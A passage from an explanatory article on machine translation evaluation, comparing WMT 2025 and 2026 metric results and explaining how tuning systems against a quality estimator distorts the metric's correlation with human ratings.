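| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | 0.736 | – | 0.924 |
| COMET22 | 0.539 | 0.610 | 0.709 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.601 | 0.789 | 0.890 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.496 | 0.770 | 0.858 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.484 | 0.426 | 0.526 | 0.724 |

COMETKiwi's 2025 score of 0.484 is a share of pairs, while its 2026 score of 0.426 is a correlation, DiIanni and Deutsch's Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). The drop therefore doesn't show that COMETKiwi got worse. On soft pairwise accuracy, the measure for whole systems, it appears to have improved a lot, but those figures aren't directly comparable either, because the 2026 competition used a "source-based" version.

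The data changed too. The 2026 figures cover eight language pairs, four of which the competition's overview (WMT, 2026) marks as new: Czech–Vietnamese, Chinese–Japanese, English–Indonesian and English–Northern Sámi. The references were now machine translations that people had corrected or an automatic process had selected, rather than translations written from scratch (WMT, 2026). Such a reference may resemble the output of the system it came from, so metrics like chrF could favour that system.

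The change of statistic may partly explain why language models looked so weak on single translations in 2025. These models often give several translations the same round score, while only about 19% of the pairs had equal human scores. A scorer could tie a random half of the pairs and order the other half perfectly wherever the raters saw a difference. It would be right on about 19% of the tied half and 81% of the other half, so its accuracy would be 0.50. That is below chrF's 0.554, although the scorer never prefers a worse translation to a better one. PDP treats a tie as a difference of zero, so it penalises a tie between two nearly equal translations only slightly.

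Comparisons within one year are safer. In 2026, Gemini and COMETKiwi both worked without references and were compared with the same human ratings, so the gap between 0.736 and 0.426 reflects a real difference in how well they judged these translations. This doesn't establish why they differed, though Gemini is newer and doesn't depend on a fixed set of translation ratings as COMETKiwi does. Very large models may not be necessary. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to assess translations, and found that the models' assessments of whole systems agreed with human judgments better than those of fine-tuned metrics did.

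### Tuning the primary model against the estimator

Translation developers often use quality metrics to improve their systems. In re-ranking, a system generates several translations and keeps the one that an estimator scores highest. Minimum Bayes risk decoding keeps the translation that is most similar, on average, to the other candidates, and a metric can measure the similarity. Developers can also use a metric as the reward when they train the system.

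Using a metric to improve a system can distort a comparison that relies on the same metric. Take four systems with human ratings of 80, 75, 70 and 65 and metric scores of 0.85, 0.82, 0.79 and 0.76. The metric ranks them in the same order as the human ratings, so Kendall's τ is 1. The third system's developers then use the metric to re-rank its outputs, which raises its human rating from 70 to 71 and its metric score from 0.79 to 0.86. The system is slightly better, but the metric now ranks it first, and τ falls to 0.33.

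*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that used such methods. The organisers based the official ranking on human ratings.

Lavie and colleagues later looked for this effect when they evaluated the metrics. They recomputed soft pairwise accuracy using only translation systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned on metrics. These systems were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

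| Scorer | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Command R7B | 0.568 | 0.478 |

COMET22 and related metrics improved, as expected if some developers had tuned their systems on them. chrF, which few developers now use for tuning, hardly changed. The translation-only sentinel improved most. Developers are unlikely to have tuned on a scorer that ignores the source text, but the sentinel has a similar design to COMET and was trained on similar ratings, so it probably gives high scores for many of the same features.

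Removing systems also changes the test in other ways. Command R7B, a small general-purpose language model, fell by 0.090, more than COMET22 rose. The evidence for tuning therefore comes mainly from the pattern across the whole COMET family rather than any single change. COMET22 was still behind chrF without the suspected systems, so tuning explains only part of the surprising 2025 results.

Tuning can weaken a correlation even when the estimator's errors are random noise. Suppose confidence and quality have a joint normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, and a system keeps the most confident of ten candidates for each input. This selection raises average confidence by 1.54 standard deviations but average quality by only 0.77. The kept outputs also span a narrower range of confidence, which lowers the correlation to 0.32. The tuning has improved quality but made the estimator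 less useful for checking the result.

Rare errors can do more damage. Suppose an estimator ranks 999 of 1,000 outputs perfectly but gives the highest confidence to the worst one. Its Spearman correlation is 0.994, so it would look almost flawless in an ordinary test. If one in 1,000 candidates is such an output, a system that picks the candidate with the highest confidence out of ten will choose a bad one about 1% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, it will do so 63% of the time. Training with the estimator's score as a reward can have a similar effect, because it makes any kind of output that scores high more common.

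A correlation measured before tuning describes the outputs that were common at that time, and tuning shifts the model towards outputs with unusually high scores. Real metrics have weaknesses that tuning can exploit. The 2025 WMT findings report that researchers who built test sets to expose flaws could still mislead automatic scorers with fluent text unrelated to the source. Adding artificial examples of such text to the training data, as MetricX-25's developers did, protects against the failures the developers anticipated.

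Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to compare versions of a system using any metric that was used in its training. A different metric is a better check, but the sentinel's result suggests that it should not be closely related to the first. The most direct check is to have people rate a sample of the tuned system's outputs, including some with the highest confidence. Developers can also retrain the estimator on these ratings, but they will need new ratings if they then tune the system against the retrained estimator.
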